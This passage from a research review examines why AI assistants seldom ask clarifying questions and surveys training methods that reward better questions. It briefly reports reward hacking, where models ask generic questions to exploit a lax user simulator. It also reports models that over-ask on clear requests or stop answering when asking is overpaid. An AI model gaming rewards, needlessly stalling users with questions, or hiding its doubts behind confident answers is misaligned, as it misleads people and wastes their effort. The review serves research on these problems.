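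Feedback training may reward confident guessing because the preference data slightly favour responses without questions. In UltraFeedback, 13.77 per cent of preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.35 per cent of dispreferred ones. If each pair has one preferred and one dispreferred response, responses with a question were preferred about 43 per cent of the time. Training can amplify this mild preference, as the calculation above shows. The count included every question, even a closing "Does that help?", so it is only a rough guide to how raters treat clarifying questions.

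#### How far the result goes

A language model produced UltraFeedback's ratings, so their tendency to disfavor clarifying questions is not direct evidence of what people prefer. The Llama results are better evidence about human ratings, though they concern systems that are now several generations old.

The raw rates also complicate the story. This table covers the emotional-support conversations.

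| Who wrote the messages | Clarifying questions | Follow-up questions | κ for clarifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.1% | 27.9% | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.1% | 29.4% | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | 0% | 10.8% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | 0.4% | 12.3% | −0.01 |
| Mistral after fine-tuning | 0.5% | 20.0% | 0.12 |
| Mistral after DPO | 0.9% | 16.0% | 0.10 |

The human kappa comes from a separate test in which pairs of counsellors independently continued 50 of the conversations. Mistral's rate of clarifying questions rose slightly after DPO and its agreement with people fell slightly, but both changes are well within the margin of error. Mistral wrote roughly a thousand messages at each stage, so the rates amount to perhaps five clarifying questions before DPO and ten after. The ten saved versions came from a single training run, so they are not ten independent tests.

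The evidence on follow-up questions is firmer because there were many more of them. GPT-3.5 Instruct, which OpenAI trained with an older procedure, asked them about as often as people did. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 asked them less than half as often. OpenAI changed more than the preference data between these models, so the comparison supports the explanation only indirectly.

### Long answers in place of questions

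Logs of real conversations show what assistants tend to do when they don't ask clarifying questions. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared public ChatGPT and Bing Chat logs with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which people played the assistant. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each turn.

The AI assistants asked clarifying questions in 2 per cent of their turns, a third of the users' rate. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also asked them in only 2 per cent of turns, so a low rate is not a fault in itself, though the tasks differed too much for a close comparison.

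The AI assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent of turns, while human assistants did so in 5 per cent. Users asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the AI assistants did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. The AI assistants seem to have covered what the user might want next, where a person would have asked. Single-turn rating could easily favour this kind of hedging, because a rater can find the right part in a long answer and approve the answer without having to use it.

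A rater who sees only one reply also misses the later problems that follow a misunderstanding. In the ChatGPT logs, the chance that a user would correct the assistant or reword a request was 12 per cent at the start of a conversation and 30 per cent when the user's previous turn had already been a correction or rewording. Some requests are harder than others, so the first failure need not have caused the second.

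Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from 1,740 opening requests in the ChatGPT logs, using a model to predict how each user would continue. The correct response was to ask a question if the model predicted that the user would have to clarify, correct or add something, and otherwise just to answer. The seven assistants tested were right on an average of 23 per cent of requests. They were right on 96 per cent of the requests that needed no question, but on only 2 per cent of those that needed one.

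Adding an instruction to ask clarifying questions, only when the predictor expected it to help, raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 54 per cent. Evidently this small model could ask questions but did not do so by default. The low scores probably exaggerate the problem, though. One request that supposedly needed clarification was "What causes tailbone pain?", which an assistant can reasonably answer at once.

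### What reward models favour

A reward model can exaggerate the preferences of the people whose ratings it learned from. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which examined expressions of doubt about facts, reports that in several preference datasets, phrases such as "I think" or "perhaps" appeared in 4.47 per cent of preferred texts and 5.02 per cent of rejected ones. Despite this small difference, an open reward model fitted to these data gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and doubtful ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap that size means that a rater would choose the plain statement more than 99 per cent of the time. The test used only the openings of answers, such as "I think it's", so it may overstate the gap for complete answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models gave higher scores to responses with a high confidence score attached,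 even when they were worse than the alternative.

Newer reward models still have this bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the leader of a standard ranking, on questions with known answers. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". A good reward model should rank the four combinations in this order:

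correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five models tended to score direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the researchers hedged the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6 per cent on average.

Fein and colleagues could reduce the bias without retraining. They found the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separated hedged from direct answers, and removed the part of each activation that lay along it. If h is the activation and p is a vector of length one in that direction, the corrected activation is

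h′ = h − (p · h) p

After the correction, the reward models tended to score hedged answers higher on questions where they had originally picked the wrong answer, and direct answers higher where they had picked the right one. The models therefore contained some usable information about their own reliability, which their general bias against hedging had hidden.

#### Vagueness scores well too

Reward models favour more than confident guesses. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement and vagueness. They rewrote responses to strengthen one feature at a time, then compared reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people. The reward models preferred the rewritten versions more than 60 per cent of the time overall. For vagueness and jargon, the models disagreed with people on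 more than half of the pairs.

A vague response here is one that makes many broad claims and few specific ones, such as saying that exercise "supports health" without explaining how. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise broad claims less because they are harder to prove wrong. If that carries over to unclear requests, an assistant could get higher ratings by saying something general about every interpretation than by committing to one. That would fit the long answers in the chat logs better than the idea that raters simply prefer confidence.

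Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vague answers, not clarifying questions. Vagueness also differs from useful hedging, in which the assistant names the possible readings of a request and explains what follows from each. Fein and colleagues tested doubt about facts rather than about the user's intent. Neither study made the comparison most relevant here, between how a reward model scores a clarifying question and how it scores a guess at what the user meant.

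### Right-or-wrong grading

Benchmarks and training tasks often check answers against a key instead of using a rater, but this also favours guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses tests that award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Some answer always has a chance p above zero of being correct, so guessing it earns p points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper grade this way. Such tests also give no credit for asking for clarification.

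Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering is then better than "I don't know" when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. Under ordinary grading t is zero, so any guess is worth making.

This analysis concerns facts. Kalai and colleagues say their definition of an error excludes ambiguity, such as when a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Applying the result to intent is an imperfect analogy because a clarifying question can lead to the right answer, while "I don't know" ends the exchange without one.

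In the earlier deletion example, a wrong deletion did twice as much harm as a right one did good, which corresponds to a penalty of 2 points. If the only alternative is to do nothing, the assistant should guess once its confidence passes two-thirds, compared with 97 per cent when it could ask. An assistant trained on a test that gives partial credit for "I don't know" would therefore still learn to guess too soon when it could have asked.

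### Training on tasks that are always complete

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks often uses right-or-wrong grading as the reward. The tasks are normally fully specified, because the checking program needs a defined goal. A model trained only on such tasks never receives a reward for asking a clarifying question or declining to answer.

The best evidence that this changes behaviour comes from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, in which Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. In each prompt, the researchers told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, but they rewarded only correct answers. After training, the models almost never declined unanswerable problems, and in some cases the refusal rate had fallen by more than 80 per cent.

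The researchers then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which lacked a necessary fact, had an ambiguous condition or contained a contradiction. Only "I don't know" earned the reward on these problems. The table shows how often three of the models declined to answer unanswerable questions after the standard training and after the mixed training.

| Model | Altered competition problems | School word problems | Factual questions |
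|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

For the two larger models, the change carried over to factual questions, which were not part of the training. The loss in performance was moderate. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dropped from 90 to 85 per cent on an easy set of answerable problems and stayed at 72 per cent on a harder one. The algorithm was the same in both cases, so the choice of tasks and rewards caused the difference. But the models learned to produce one fixed phrase. The experiment doesn't show that they would learn to ask for the missing fact, or that training on ordinary requests would have the same effect as training on mathematics problems.

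#### A stage-by-stage comparison

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of the open Tülu 3 model saved after each stage of training. Its 20 datasets include questions with false premises, questions with no known answer and requests whose intent is unclear. A model abstains if it does not give a definite answer, whether by admitting ignorance, adding a caveat or asking for clarification.

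Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both tended to increase appropriate abstention in most categories. The main exception was that supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced abstention on questions that lacked necessary context, such as a dosage question that omits the patient's weight. The last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, reduced abstention.

These results support the idea that training on checkable tasks discourages restraint, but they count against the claim that preference training always does. The two can be reconciled if DPO taught Tülu to add caveats or reject false premises without teaching it to ask questions. The overall scores can't show whether this happened, because they use a broad definition of abstention.

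Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average. This is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning than its frequent use suggests, because the two models, a DeepSeek R1 distillation and s1.1, learned to reason by imitating other models' worked solutions, not through reinforcement learning of their own. They may still have copied habits that reinforcement learning had produced in the models they imitated.

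The reasoning models' working often included doubts, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem can't be solved, but their answers seldom mention it. This resembles the way models can recognise ambiguity without asking about it, and is what we would expect if the reward depended only on the final answer.

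### Other explanations

At least three other things could make assistants reluctant to ask, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Raters judge one turn at a time | Preference training makes questions rarer, unless raters judge finished conversations |
| Questions are rare in training text and example dialogues | Models ask too seldom even before preference training |
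| Users prefer quick answers | Users still choose the guess after seeing how both conversations end |
| Product settings discourage interruption | The same model asks more without the product's instructions |

The rarity of questions in the training data explains part of the problem. Before any DPO, the Mistral model in *Grounding Gaps* asked clarifying questions about a sixth as often as people did. Only 12 per cent of the UltraChat dialogues it had learned from contained any question from the assistant. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly suggest that Tülu's drop during fine-tuning occurred because its example dialogues included few requests with missing context. In their 2025 study, Shaikh and colleagues add that even models without instruction training tend to follow instructions, probably because pretraining text contains many examples of people doing so.

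Most of the shortfall in clarifying questions may therefore predate preference training. Preference training can still be partly at fault, because developers use it to correct a model's existing habits, and ratings that favour a guess don't train the model to ask.

Users may also have good reasons to prefer a guess. If the burden of answering a question is more than 0.3 on the scale above, the rater who chose the guess was right. Users spend a lot of effort correcting assistants, but that doesn't show they would prefer questions, because some people would rather correct a draft than answer a question about it. None of these studies measured the burden of answering.

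Product settings also affect how often assistants ask questions. In *LHAW*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked more than twice as many questions when its instructions described the user as available as when they described the user as busy. Microsoft's instructions to Bing Chat may have discouraged questions, but Shaikh and colleagues could not see them. However, Mistral also asked very little when the researchers ran it themselves without any company's product instructions, so settings can't be the whole explanation.

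#### What would separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would train copies of one model from the same starting point, each on judgements from a different group of raters. Both groups would write down their intent beforehand and see the same requests and first replies. One group would judge immediately, while the other would first answer any question the model asked and read its final response. If only the copy trained on immediate judgements asked fewer questions after training, that would be strong evidence for the single-turn explanation. If both copies asked fewer, raters probably do prefer quick answers, at least if they scored the outcomes instead of merely voting.

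A second comparison would vary how many example dialogues contain a clarifying question while keeping the preference data fixed. If models that saw more clarifying questions still asked more of them after preference training, the shortage of examples would be the larger cause. If preference training removed the difference, the ratings would be the larger cause.

Developers could supply some of the evidence without new training. They could publish how often raters preferred a direct answer to a clarifying question, separately for clear and unclear requests. They could also release results for the same model with and without its product instructions. To learn what users want when a request is unclear, they could randomly show either a clarifying question or a best guess, then ask for a rating once the task is finished. These raters would have a real need and would know whether the guess had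 met it.

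## How are models trained to ask better questions?

In most methods for training a model to ask better questions, researchers take a task whose full intent they know and hide part of that intent from the model. The model receives the incomplete request and can question a user simulator that has the missing information. A program then compares the model's final result with the full intent and computes a reward. Training on this reward makes the questions that led to good results more likely.

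For example, researchers could shorten the request "delete the superseded reports, but keep a copy" to "delete the old reports". A model that asks which reports the user means and whether to keep a copy can earn the full reward, while one that simply deletes last year's reports earns little. This method avoids the problem of single-turn ratings treating a question as an unfinished answer. It also requires no recorded human conversations, so researchers can generate as many practice conversations as their budget allows.

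An early example is *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), which generated 25,500 combinations of a task and a persona. A model called the Questioner talked to a Roleplayer, which had the persona's preferences, while an Oracle that could see those preferences wrote a high-quality response. A question was good if the conversation it produced made the Questioner more likely to write something like the Oracle's response. *STaR-GATE* fine-tuned the Questioner on its good questions and repeated the process. After two rounds, its responses were preferred to the original model's on 72 per cent of tasks.

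### Rating a question by the answers it leads to

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to preference training. They used factual questions for which several human annotators had supplied different answers, often because they had read the question differently. Each distinct answer stands for one simulated user. The method then works as follows:

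1. The model writes six candidate clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question according to their own reading.
3. The model reads each reply and gives that user a final answer.
4. A clarifying question scores the share of users who got the answer they expected. The direct answer goes to every user and is scored in the same way.
5. The scores determine which response in each pair is better, with ties going to the direct answer, and DPO trains the model on these pairs.

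Suppose a question has two possible answers, one for each of two users. A direct answer satisfies one user and scores 0.5. A clarifying question that separates the two readings scores 1 if the model can answer both correctly. If the model can answer only one, or if the clarifying question is too general to separate the readings, asking also scores 0.5, and the method breaks the tie in favor of the direct answer. The method therefore rewards a clarifying question only when the model can use the reply.

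The researchers trained three small open models and measured F1, which combines the share of expected answers a model found and the share of its answers that were right.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Then DPO, with questions rated by an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
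| Then DPO, with questions rated by the answers they led to | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The last two rows use the same candidate questions and training algorithm and differ only in the ratings, so the gap of four to six points is good evidence that rating questions by their outcomes produces more useful ones. The ordinary reward model, trained on single-turn preferences, made Llama 3 slightly worse than imitation alone.

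The comparison with direct answers is less convincing. Asking improved the results on unambiguous questions by 12 to 15 points, about as much as on ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that clarifying questions help a model recover correct answers in general. But the simulated user was given the expected answer before it replied. Although the researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, the others could still narrow down the possibilities. A real person who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer and couldn't give such hints.

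The method was also better at teaching models what to ask than when to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering asked about 56 per cent of the time. Its choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for a version that asked equally often but at random. That measure is a little unfair, since the model has no reason to ask about an ambiguous question if it can't use the reply. Even so, its F1 was only 0.9 points higher than the random version's.

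### Rewarding the whole conversation

A factual question needs at most one round of clarification, but writing an article or a program may take many. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore reward each message by how well the rest of the conversation is likely to go. If t is the conversation up to and including the message, f is a possible continuation and g is the user's goal, the reward is

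reward(message) = E over f of R(t + f, g)

where R scores a whole conversation:

R = task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + judged engagement

Task success compares the final product with a reference, for example by running tests on code. The middle term penalizes the text the user has to read and write, at a rate λ, up to a maximum of 1. A language model rates how engaging the conversation was. The researchers estimate the average over f by having a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns. Looking two turns ahead gave most of the benefit with a reasonable amount of computation.

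One of their examples shows why future turns matter. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model immediately writes one that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. The trained model first asks about the tokenizer and other details. A language model judging helpfulness rated the immediate code higher, but the reward that accounted for future turns was higher for the questions, because they led to a program that passed its tests.

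The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with the same model instructed to ask questions. They report that task performance improved by an average of 18.5 per cent, but from low starting scores. The share of mathematics problems solved rose from 12.5 to 16.5 per cent, and the share of coding problems from 11 to 13 per cent. Engagement rose by 46 per cent, but a judge's view of engagement was also part of the reward, so that figure is weaker evidence that users were better served.

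A version trained only on coding was tested on questions about short passages of text. It asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent before training. It also asked needlessly on 28 per cent of the clear ones, up from 10 per cent.

#### What 201 people made of it

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person used the original model, the original model instructed to ask questions, or the trained model, without knowing which. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with the trained model, and people spent 10.4 per cent less time than with the original. People took longest with the instructed model, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over."

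People liked how the trained model made them think of things they hadn't considered, but one said it asked for information they had already given. The experiment required at least eight turns of conversation, so it could not show whether people would have preferred to get a quick draft and stop.

### Recovering what the user left out

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* applies the theory of the value of information more directly. Its task is to help someone describe a picture for an image generator to produce. The researchers chose pictures because nobody describes every detail of one, and because a collection of photographs with very detailed captions gave them full descriptions.

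A language model breaks each caption into separate details. Every detail has an importance weight w between 0 and 1, and a yes-or-no check such as "Is the car red?" The program then hides between 1 and 15 details, choosing important ones more often, and another model rewrites the rest as a natural request. The assistant questions a simulated user who has the full caption but answers only what it asks. Finally the assistant writes its own description, and a judge applies the checks for the hidden details. The recovered utility is

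u = Σ wᵢ cᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where both sums run over the hidden details, and cᵢ is 1 if the final description passes the check for detail i and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the hidden details are a red car (weight 0.9), a cat on the left (0.6) and a wet road (0.3). An assistant that learns only the car's colour recovers half of the missing utility (0.9/1.8), while one that learns only about the road recovers a sixth (0.3/1.8).

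This reward is closely related to V(q), the expected result after the user answers a question minus the expected result before the answer. Adding up these differences over a conversation cancels the intermediate terms, leaving the expected final result minus what the assistant could have achieved from the request alone. The request is fixed, so a model that maximises the final result also maximises the total value of its questions, if it uses the answers well. A question that is useful only because of later questions also gets credit.

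However, the researchers trained the model with all weights set to 1. They report that weighted and unweighted scores correlate at 0.985 or above, so the choice probably made little difference on these pictures. But with equal weights, the experiment hardly tests whether a model can learn to put important questions first. In the deletion example, one missing detail can matter far more than all the others together.

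#### Limited patience

Real users may stop answering, so the researchers also built an impatient simulated user. If the assistant can ask at most B questions, the probability that the user's patience runs out by question b is

P(patience ≤ b) = (b/B)^1.5

When the limit is ten questions, the user stops by the fifth in about 35 per cent of conversations. On average, the user answers roughly two-thirds of the questions allowed. The assistant does not know when the user will stop, so it should ask the most valuable questions early.

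#### Training and simulated results

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as the assistant on only 290 pictures. For each picture, the model held 32 separate conversations, and the training signal for each conversation was its reward minus the average reward of the 32. For example, if the average reward is 0.4, a conversation that recovers 0.6 of the hidden details gets +0.2. Details that the model can guess from the request tend to appear in all 32 results, so they cancel out and leave the effect of the questions.

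In tests on 78 new pictures, the assistant could ask one question for each hidden detail. The untrained model recovered 27.7 per cent of the details from a patient user, and the trained model recovered 78.2 per cent. When they couldn't ask questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8 per cent and the trained model 13.6 per cent, so the improvement came from the conversations rather than better guessing.

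When the trained model had to decide for itself when to stop, it asked fewer questions and recovered fewer details than when it had to use its full allowance of questions. This is unsurprising, because the number of questions was fixed during training, so the model had no practice at stopping. Its questions were also considerably longer. In the tests where the assistants chose how much to ask, training raised recovery by about 45 to 58 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for the number of questions and the length of the dialogue and the final description, the advantage was 6 to 17 points, so much of the gain in those tests, though not all of it, came with more conversation.

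Training with impatient users brought no clear benefit. In tests with impatient users, the model trained with them recovered 65.9 per cent of the details, while the model trained with patient users recovered 69.1 per cent.

#### Results with real people

The researchers then ran a preregistered study, publishing their plan before they collected the data. Participants saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. The assistant then wrote the final description, and the generator produced one image from it. Each person completed six rounds, three with the untrained model and three with the model trained on patient users. The analysis covers 76 people and 456 rounds. The researchers relaxed their planned time limit for excluding participants by five minutes, which affected three people.

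To measure success, they converted the result and the original into embeddings, which represent a text or image as a list of numbers, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two. Identical items score 1. The first two rows below show how much the conversation improved this score over the participant's opening prompt.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
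| Improvement in the image | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Tokens generated by the assistant | 5,563 | 2,698 |

After adjustment for the picture and the number of questions, the trained model's advantage in similarity was 0.034 for the description (95 per cent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.052) and 0.014 for the image (0.005 to 0.024). People answered 2.3 fewer questions with it (1.7 to 2.8). The trained model had no significant advantage in rounds with one answer or none, but it did better on every measure of similarity in rounds with three to five answers.

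The training clearly carried over from simulated users to real ones, and it roughly doubled what people gained from the conversation. The practical importance of that gain is less clear. A change of 0.014 in cosine similarity is hard to interpret, and the study did not establish that people found the images more satisfying. Participants' opening prompts already had a median of 74 words, so the model may have had less to find out than in the simulations.

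The savings in effort are also mixed. People answered fewer questions, but each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer. Rounds were 94 seconds shorter on average, perhaps partly because people spent less time waiting for the assistant, since the trained model generated fewer than half as many tokens.

### Prices, information and checklists

Other recent methods follow the same recipe but reward different things. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put an explicit price on the user's effort. Their reward for a conversation is

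R = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the final answer)

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The model is told both prices at the start and can guess, cover several readings in one answer, or ask a question. Suppose that asking would raise the expected accuracy by 10 points, and that covering two readings would raise it by the same amount but add eight words. At prices of 2 per question and 5 per word, the model should ask. At 20 per question and 0.1 per word, it should cover both readings. At 20 and 5, it should guess.

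To train Gemma 2 9B, the researchers sampled many conversations at each pair of penalties, found the sequence of actions with the best average reward across the possible interpretations, and fine-tuned the model on good examples of that sequence. On questions about financial documents, the trained model asked for clarification on 43 per cent of ambiguous questions and 21 per cent of clear ones. It earned a higher reward than policies of always asking or always guessing. It asked less as the penalty per question rose, even at penalties it had not seen in training. The untrained model, given the same penalties in its instructions, ignored them on one set of questions and asked more as the penalty rose on another.

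This is close to what the theory recommends, with α as the penalty for asking. It also lets one model suit both a driver listening to spoken answers and an office worker reading a screen. But someone still has to choose the penalties, and the researchers leave inferring them from users' behaviour to future work.

#### Rewarding information gain

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward each question by how much the exchange increases the probability that a model assigns to the user's true goal. If G is a written statement of that goal, L its length in tokens, x the conversation so far, q the question and o the answer, the reward is

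R = (1/L) × [log P(G | x, q, o) − log P(G | x)]

A model that asks no question receives zero reward. An irrelevant question can receive a negative reward, because the extra text may make the true goal look less likely. This gives the model an incentive not to ask.

The researchers found that the simulator had to be strict. If it revealed the goal in response to any question, the model could earn a high reward by asking generic questions. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers intended. Their simulator reveals task information only when a question is specific and relevant.

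In one paper, a small model of 1.7 billion parameters was trained to ask questions on behalf of a separate agent that handled shop and airline requests. Across five different agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, with only 0.3 extra steps per task. The paper's headline figure gives this gain as 3.7 per cent, though it is strictly 3.7 percentage points. The average weights the two groups of tasks equally, although there were 115 shop tasks and only 50 airline tasks, and most of the gain came from the airline tasks. If every task is weighted equally, the improvement is about 2.6 points.

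The agents' own limits may explain why the gain was not larger. One agent succeeded on 15.4 per cent of tasks with vague requests and 18 per cent when it had the user's full intent from the start. The trained questioner raised the agent's success rate to 17.8 per cent, nearly all of the possible gain. It asked 1.3 questions per task, while the same small model before training asked 4.2 and didn't help. When the researchers instead rewarded questions that a language model judged to be good, the success rate fell below the rate with no questions.

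As with other uses of information gain, the reward does not depend on the stakes, so a token in the goal that determines which flight the agent cancels counts as much as any other token.

#### Rewarding items on a checklist

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, use a rubric, a list of the details missing from each request. They removed details from examination questions in mathematics, medicine and other subjects to create a test called AskBench, and made their training data in the same way. A judge compares each message with the rubric and assigns a reward:

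| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before its last turn | −2 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1 |
| On the last turn, answers correctly | 1 |
| On the last turn, answers wrongly | −1 |
| On the last turn, is still asking | −2 |

After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 61.5 per cent of the incomplete questions correctly, up from 33.2 per cent. It obtained every missing detail before giving 68 per cent of its answers, up from 21 per cent. Asking accounts for only part of the gain in accuracy, because the model also became much better at complete examination questions, rising from 65 to 94 per cent on one medical test. The increase in how often it obtained every missing detail is therefore better evidence that its questions improved.

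The model also learned to ask when it shouldn't. On a separate set of clearly specified tasks, it responded directly every time before training, but only 62.5 per cent of the time afterwards. The set may be tiny, since every rate reported for it is a multiple of one-eighth, but the rewards make the result plausible. The practice requests had details missing, and the model always lost 2 points for answering early, even if the answer was right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model tested for comparison, answered 57 per cent of the incomplete questions correctly although it rarely obtained all the missing details. Many of the questions evidently didn't need complete clarification, but the model was still penalised for answering without it.

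### When asking pays too well

Rewarding a model too much for asking questions can make it ask constantly. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with models that identify objects in images. The objects are initially hard to see, for example because something blocks them, and the model can ask the user to move the obstacle or improve the picture. These requests concern facts about the scene, not the user's intent, but balancing the reward poses the same problem.

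The researchers gave 1 point for a correct identification, 0 for a wrong one, and r points for any valid request for help, with r set to 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They awarded the r points as soon as the model asked, whether or not the request led to a correct answer. A model that is right with probability p therefore scores higher on average by answering than by asking only when p is greater than r. At r = 0.5, it should answer when p is above 50 per cent. At r = 1, answering never scores higher on average than asking, whatever the value of p.

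Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, made an average of 0.4 requests per image and identified 11 per cent of the objects. With r at 0.5, it made 0.9 requests and identified 37.4 per cent. With r at 0.75, it made 1.2 requests and identified 38.6 per cent. With r at 1, it made 15.1 requests and rarely answered. Its accuracy on frames from instructional videos was then 5.4 per cent, compared with 55.6 per cent with r at 0.75.

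Another model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, did not collapse under the same reward. With r set to 1, it made 3.7 requests per image and identified 40.7 per cent of the objects. When the model is certain, asking and answering earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine which one it learns to do. A designer who tested only this model might have concluded that the reward was safe.

De Min and colleagues also found that a model can ask often without understanding what would help. They replaced the useful requests with irrelevant ones, such as rewinding the video when the image was a drawing. Some untrained models that had asked often kept choosing these requests, and one made requests even more often than before.

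The methods described above use various means to prevent excessive asking.

| Study | What limits questions | Tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Ties go to the direct answer | No |
| Wu and colleagues | A charge for the length of the conversation | Yes, 201 |
| *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* | A fixed number of questions | Yes, 76 |
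| Berant and colleagues | A stated price per question | No |
| Deng and colleagues | Silence earns zero, and poor questions can earn less | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Penalties for irrelevant questions and for never answering | No |

### What simulated users leave out

How well training with simulated users works depends on how closely they resemble real ones. Simulators are generally given the user's complete intent, so they can answer almost any relevant question, but people often can't. *Asking What Matters*, which studies clarification in software engineering, concludes that a good question must be about something that affects the result, and the user must be able to answer it. Training with a simulator that knows everything teaches a model to ask about what affects the result, but not to consider whether the user can answer.

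Simulated users also know what they want. Even the participants in the picture study partly did, because they could look at the target photograph throughout. Someone designing a poster has no such photograph and may form a preference only when the assistant asks or shows a draft. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusions may not extend to people whose preferences are uncertain or changing.

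Most user simulators also don't forget what they said, misread questions or pick an option just to end the conversation. A model trained only with reliable answers has no reason to learn to check a surprising one. It would also overestimate how useful its questions are, since wrong answers make them less useful.

Patience is the only human limit that researchers have tried to simulate, and their simulated users did not behave like real people. The simulated users stopped answering after a random number of questions, however good the questions were, whereas real participants stopped sooner with the better assistant. The researchers suggest that people keep answering while something important remains unsaid and stop once they feel understood. A simulator could imitate this, since it has access to the details the assistant is still missing.

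A model may also learn the quirks of one simulator. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by using one simulator for training and another for testing. Zhao and colleagues used the same language model to play the user, assign the rewards and grade the main tests, although they report that other judges largely agreed about which final answers were correct. Dai and colleagues, whose training mainly made a small model confidently wrong less often, also used simulated shoppers for both training and testing.

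The two studies with people support the claim that training can improve what an assistant asks, but they provide much less evidence about whether it learns when to ask. In the picture study, the assistant asked a question at every turn and the participant decided when to stop. In the writing study, everyone began with a rough idea and had to continue for at least eight turns. Neither study mixed clear and unclear requests to test whether the assistant asked only about the unclear ones.

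## Can an assistant be built directly from assistance games?

The methods described so far reward a model for the results of its questions and leave it to work out what the user might want. A more direct approach is to write the task as an assistance game, in which the human and the assistant share a reward that depends on something only the human knows, and have the assistant solve it. Laidlaw and colleagues describe two obstacles that had limited this approach to toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant has to plan while unsure of the goal, which becomes unmanageable as the number of goals grows. It also needs an accurate model of how people behave, because it infers the goal from their actions and has to predict how they will respond to its own.

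*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that planning is hard even in a very simple game. In each round the human sees an intent and takes one action, and the assistant sees that action and replies. With N intents, H human actions and A assistant actions, there are H^N × A^H pairs of strategies, or 10^20 if there are ten of each. The paper gives efficient learning algorithms that, over many rounds, approach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the reward of the best pair. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Even the 63 per cent guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm, which no real user would do. A practical assistant therefore has to exploit special structure in its task or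 do without a guarantee.

### Games small enough to solve

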